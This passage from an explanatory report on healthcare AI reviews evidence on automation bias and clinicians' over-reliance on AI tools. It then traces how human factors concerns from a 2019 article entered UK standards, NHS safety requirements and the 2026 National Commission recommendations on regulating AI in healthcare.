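Physicians sometimes make good use of a language model's advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan with 60 physicians, all trained to use language models, and KAUST reports a gain of 27.5 percentage points. KAUST credits the training, but every physician had received it, so the trial is better evidence that the model helps than that the training does. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions eliminated much of the gain.

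The strongest evidence for reducing human involvement comes from breast screening. A Swedish trial randomised 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading, which cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The AI-supported group had more cancers detected at screening (6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0) and no more than the standard group between screening rounds, when missed tumours would be expected to show up. Fewer human readings did not make screening less safe on these measures, although the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

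Bienefeld and colleagues turn this argument into a rule. If clinicians can't interpret, predict or control a system and it is less reliable than they are, hospitals should reduce its role or stop holding clinicians accountable for it. If such a system is at least as reliable as clinicians, hospitals should consider letting it work alone, because people who can't tell when it is wrong will sometimes overrule it when it is right.

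A human factors researcher could accept much of this. The 2019 article did not claim that adding a person makes a system safe, and it used examples from driving to show how badly people perform as a last-minute backup. Making clinicians formally responsible may not help either. In one of Romeo and Conti's studies, on personnel selection, warning people that the AI could be wrong made them check it more carefully, while stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. Sujan and colleagues recommended, in eight principles published in 2022, that designers support the person's awareness and judgement, which is a different remedy from requiring a signature.

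The researcher would object, however, to assuming that software that is reliable in one hospital will be reliable in the next. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. An independent evaluation across 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Applying a rule that lets reliable systems work alone would have required that evidence before the hospitals began using the model. The case also offers little support for human supervision. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time and could not have calculated the miss rate, so someone has to monitor the results across the whole hospital.

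Sánchez suggests that these results may differ because some AI conclusions are easier to check than others. An endoscopist can check a highlighted polyp with a quick look, but checking a fluent diagnosis from a chatbot takes about as much work as making the diagnosis. Human checking should therefore add more when the AI's conclusion is easier to verify. Nobody has tested this directly, but it fits the trials better than a general rule for or against human involvement.

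### What remains untested

The largest gap in the evidence concerns the pump itself. In most experiments on wrong advice, a doctor looks at one case on a screen alongside the AI's answer. In the 2019 scenario, a nurse has several patients and several machines, each of which has been working unattended for hours. Studies in a simulator or on a ward would be needed to show whether that nurse would notice a failing pump and how much warning they would need. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 earlier reviews and found little mature evidence from systems in routine care.

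The suggestion that less skilled clinicians will produce worse training data, and so worse algorithms, also remains speculation. Testing it would take years of records on both clinicians and the software trained on their readings. Strong and colleagues found that researchers seldom raised deskilling and had not systematically followed clinicians over time to look for it.

It is equally unclear whether automation gives nurses more time with each patient or simply more patients. The Swedish screening trial shows that AI can save radiologists a great deal of time, but its published results cover cancers and workload, not how the radiologists used that time.

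## How far have these arguments entered UK standards and regulation?

The 2019 article has reached UK guidance and standards mainly through Mark Sujan and the University of York. Sujan wrote York's guidance on how people interact with healthcare AI, and York's programme helped add clauses on over-reliance to a British Standard. In 2026 a national commission asked the UK's device regulator for human factors guidance on AI. This request resembles the article's argument, but no link between the two has been shown.

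### From York to a British Standard

Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Considering human-machine interaction*, part of York's practical guidance on safety assurance, Sujan cites the 2019 article for its central claim that human factors problems emerge when AI joins a clinical team. Sujan concludes that this leaves gaps in assurance and that "rigorous" human factors work should fill them. The guidance doesn't name any methods for doing so. It consists mostly of the eight principles from the CIEHF white paper, to which Sujan refers readers for details. The citation shows that York's programme accepted the argument, which is unsurprising, since it had funded the article.

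BS 30440, a British Standard for validating healthcare AI, is better evidence of influence because people outside Sujan's team had to agree to it. Haider Husain, who chaired the panel behind it, credits work with the York programme for the standard's human factors clauses. He lists usability, consistency, training, explanation, control, automation bias and over-reliance as "critical components" in a statement in the University of York's *Safer AI in healthcare*. A company that wanted its insulin pump to meet the standard would therefore have to consider whether nurses might trust the pump too much, as well as whether it gives the right dose.

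York says that the white paper itself influenced the standard. Husain's statement mentions neither the white paper nor the 2019 article, and York has an interest in showing that its research had an effect. The safest reading is that people from the programme helped to shape the clauses, drawing on ideas they had also published. York also reports about 2,500 visits and downloads for the white paper in its first year, but these don't measure how readers used it.

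British Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. A company could ignore BS 30440 without breaking the law, but a hospital could refuse to buy a product that didn't meet it. The standard's clauses on over-reliance will therefore have the most effect if hospitals ask suppliers to meet them.

### What staff, patients and regulators wanted

In *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Sujan, White and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 hospital staff, five technology developers, four patients and four people from regulation and standards about what would make an AI pump safe. All four authors had also written the 2019 article. They carried out the interviews between May and November 2019, and the article came out that November, so the participants could hardly have been responding to it.

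The interviewers presented manual, automated and autonomous versions of the insulin scenario. In the manual version, a nurse checks about 70 pieces of information before starting the pump.

The 2019 article had asked whether automation would give nurses more time for patients. One intensive care nurse doubted that the pump would save much time. Nurses adjust pumps while they assess the patient, the nurse said, so automation "would probably only free up seconds". The pump might even give nurses one less reason to look at the patient. The same nurse said that staff can sometimes tell from a patient's appearance that things are going badly before any number shows it.

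A member of the hospital's education staff feared that colleagues would trust a fully automated pump too much, and asked what would make the pump alert them. If it had reached the top of its normal range, four millilitres of insulin an hour, and the patient's blood sugar was still 25, it could raise the rate to six, eight or twelve before giving any sign that something was wrong. Other participants had seen colleagues lose skills after the hospital introduced earlier systems. One developer compared the nurse's new role to monitoring a nuclear power plant from a control room, which would require different training from operating a pump.

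The participants were less worried about the rules. Several thought existing practice for medical devices was a good place to start, including independent review, a clear statement of what the device is for and a reasoned safety argument. One AI developer wanted the same procedures and evidence for AI as for any other device. That position is hard to reconcile with the complaint Sujan, Furniss and their colleagues made in 2020 that existing standards did not cover human factors, because applying the old procedures unchanged to AI would preserve any such gap.

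Participants saw a new problem in software that keeps learning after a hospital has installed it. One solution is to monitor the software continuously. Another is to lock the algorithm, retrain a copy on new data and release the copy only after testing. Both need information from hospitals, but participants said that manufacturers had only sporadic contact with users, often after something had gone wrong. One developer asked who would pay for collecting the data.

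Participants also worried that blame for an incident might fall on clinicians, even though an AI system can record much of what happened. They thought investigations would need AI experts and the system's developers as well as hospital staff.

The conversations lasted 20 to 45 minutes and were about a machine that nobody had used. All the staff and patients came from one English hospital. Sujan and colleagues set out to describe a range of views, so the study can't show how common any of them was. Its most useful contribution is practical detail from people who do the work, such as the nurse's point about seconds.

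### Clinical safety in the NHS

In England, two mandatory NHS standards govern the clinical safety of health software. DCB0129 applies to the companies that make it, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other organisations that put it into use. Both require the organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer (a registered clinician with suitable training), keep a log of hazards, and write a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

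The division between the two standards fits the 2019 argument. A pump that is safe on a ward with one nurse to each patient may be unsafe where a nurse has four, and DCB0160 makes the hospital responsible for assessing its own use of the product. But the standards mainly prescribe a process for managing risk, and the results depend largely on which hazards people think to log. A safety officer might consider only software faults and overlook the possibility that nurses could stop checking the pump. The process therefore allows for human factors but doesn't guarantee the kind of task analysis that the Derby team carried out.

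Sean White of NHS Digital and Ibrahim Habli of York, who co-wrote the article, also worked on assurance for the software itself. With Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), they reviewed whether healthcare could use AMLAS, a York method for building a safety argument about a machine learning component. They started from the problem that regulators had devised their frameworks for software that mostly follows written rules, whereas machine learning systems derive their behaviour from data. AMLAS addresses this mismatch, but a sound argument about the component does not show how a nurse will respond to it, so a hospital would need evidence on both.

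### The National Commission

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. In September 2025 it set up the independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on new rules. The Commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, which the MHRA (2026) summarised before the Commission made its recommendations.

Respondents broadly agreed that AI should support clinicians' decisions and not replace them. Patients and the public expected a human to check clinical decisions that involved AI, and industry respondents supported such safeguards. Healthcare professionals warned that staff might rely on AI rather than their own judgement, and that a lack of training could increase automation bias.

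This is close to what the 2019 article warned about, but the remedies are less well supported than the warning. In experiments since 2019, trained physicians have followed bad advice, so neither human review nor a training course is enough by itself. Training would help more if hospitals also measured how often staff caught the software's mistakes.

The groups differed on how strict the current rules are. Among patients and the public, 77% thought the framework too loose or somewhat loose. Among industry respondents, 65% thought it somewhat or too restrictive, and one industry organisation warned that "excessively burdensome frameworks" could hold back technologies that would benefit patients. More healthcare professionals considered the rules loose than restrictive (52% against 37%), while more healthcare providers considered them restrictive than loose (48% against 38%). Respondents chose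 to take part, so the figures don't measure national opinion.

The warning about overregulation has some merit. If a tool would catch cancers that doctors now miss, patients are harmed while it waits for approval. But at least 61% of respondents in every main group, including industry, disagreed that current post-market surveillance, the monitoring of devices already in use, was sufficient, so industry respondents did not simply want fewer rules. A company can consistently want its device to reach patients sooner and to be monitored more closely afterwards.

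ABHI, a trade body for health technology companies, argued in its submission that device enforcement focuses on tangible failures, whereas software can cause harm indirectly, through misleading output or through users who trust it too much. It said regulators would have to find such harm by monitoring performance, without waiting for a "smoking gun". This is a strong argument for monitoring, because a doctor who misses a tumour after the software has missed it may never know there was anything to report. The MHRA also found that some healthcare professionals were unaware that its Yellow Card scheme for reporting safety problems already covered AI devices.

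### The recommendations of September 2026

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI published its report, with 44 recommendations, on 10 September 2026. The health technology news outlet HTN quotes the Commission's observation that AI products may "depend on the data, workflows, people and organisations around them" (*National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). Sujan, Furniss and their co-authors made much the same argument seven years earlier.

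The National Commission wants the MHRA to give manufacturers guidance on including human factors in the design, development and testing of software and AI-enabled devices, according to *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) by the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety risks in England. Of the Commission's recommendations, this is the closest to Furniss and colleagues' work. The MHRA has had general human factors guidance for medical devices since 2017, so only the focus on software and AI is new.

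MHRA guidance would influence manufacturers more than the CIEHF white paper does, because the MHRA can act against unsafe devices. But since it would still be guidance, its effect would depend on whether the MHRA expected companies to provide evidence that they had followed it. A manufacturer could confirm in a usability test that nurses can find every button without learning whether they would notice a wrong dose after six uneventful hours.

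The proposal for staged authorisation could fill some of that gap. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares it to L-plates for learner drivers. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation once the model had been shown to be safe and to work well in practice. HTN adds that the first hospitals to use a model would have to show they were ready for AI, and that the trial period would include extra risk controls and evidence gathering.

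Hospitals could use such a period to collect the missing evidence on the insulin pump from real wards, but they would need to record more than the pump's doses and errors. Those would show how well the software performed, but not whether the nurse had stopped looking at the pump. The L-plate comparison is also slightly misleading, because the staff would be learning too, and their habits might change after the supervision ended.

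The Commission also proposed dividing responsibility among manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators. Contracts between a manufacturer and a hospital would specify which risks each had to control, so that frontline staff were not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". This directly addresses the fear of blame in the 2019 interviews. It would also help prevent harm, because a nurse can't reduce the number of patients on a shift or change an alarm setting that the manufacturer has fixed.

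There is agreement on the principle but not on who should be liable for harm. In the call for evidence, 77% to 88% of respondents, depending on the group, thought the law on liability was insufficient or had gaps. Some wanted the clinician who used the system to be liable, others the healthcare provider, and others the manufacturer.

The Commission recommended an AI readiness "toolbox" that hospitals could use to assess themselves and learn from one another. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, the charity that was the Commission's research partner, said the "real test" would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI safely. Her caution is fair, because a hospital with too few nurses may also lack the staff to study how nurses use a new system.

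On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations and set out initial next steps for each (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026). The MHRA also opened applications for a third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing how regulation works on real AI products. This phase will focus on monitoring devices in use and managing them safely throughout their life (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026). The government is now committed to the human factors recommendation, but what manufacturers do differently will depend on the detail of the guidance.

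The match is best described as a shared concern, since it does not show that the 2019 article influenced the Commission. The MHRA's ten main findings from the call for evidence mention neither the article nor the white paper. The Commission heard from more than 12,000 people over the year, and many of them could have learned about over-reliance from their own work or from other research.

### Software that writes the notes

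HSSIB welcomed the human factors recommendation. Its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, said that the Commission had "crucially" recognised the role of human factors in safer care. HSSIB had recently begun its own investigation of hospitals' use of ambient voice technology, software that listens to a conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the notes. Benneyworth called the technology a good example of AI that is spreading quickly before people fully understand its implications for patient safety.

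Voice technology is a difficult case for the new rules because much of it may fall outside device regulation. Recent MHRA guidance, quoted by HTN, confirms that some of these products are not medical devices under the current framework, including those intended only to transcribe or summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes "for a clinician to review". The MHRA advises users of such products to consider carefully what they need for safe deployment.

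Relying on a clinician's review deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. A doctor at the end of a long clinic may skim a fluent summary and miss that it has left out an allergy. The 2019 article described this kind of error of omission, which becomes more likely if the previous hundred summaries were correct. Yet the human factors guidance that the Commission wants for manufacturers might not cover products outside device regulation. The Commission also recommended updating the definition of a medical device, which could change which products are regulated.

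AI tools regulated as medical devices can still receive little scrutiny. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes a workshop on TORTUS, a voice tool built on a large language model. The company had declared it a Class I device, the lowest-risk category, in which most manufacturers register their products without outside assessment. The workshop examined how new functions and real-world use can change a product's proper classification. According to HTN, the Commission found that manufacturers had declared many AI products Class I, and that some might need more oversight before hospitals use them.

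The NHS's clinical safety standards matter more for tools outside device regulation. NHS England's April 2025 guidance on AI note-taking directs suppliers to DCB0129 and organisations that adopt the tools to DCB0160. The hospital's clinical safety officer may then be best placed to find out whether doctors still read the notes before approving them.
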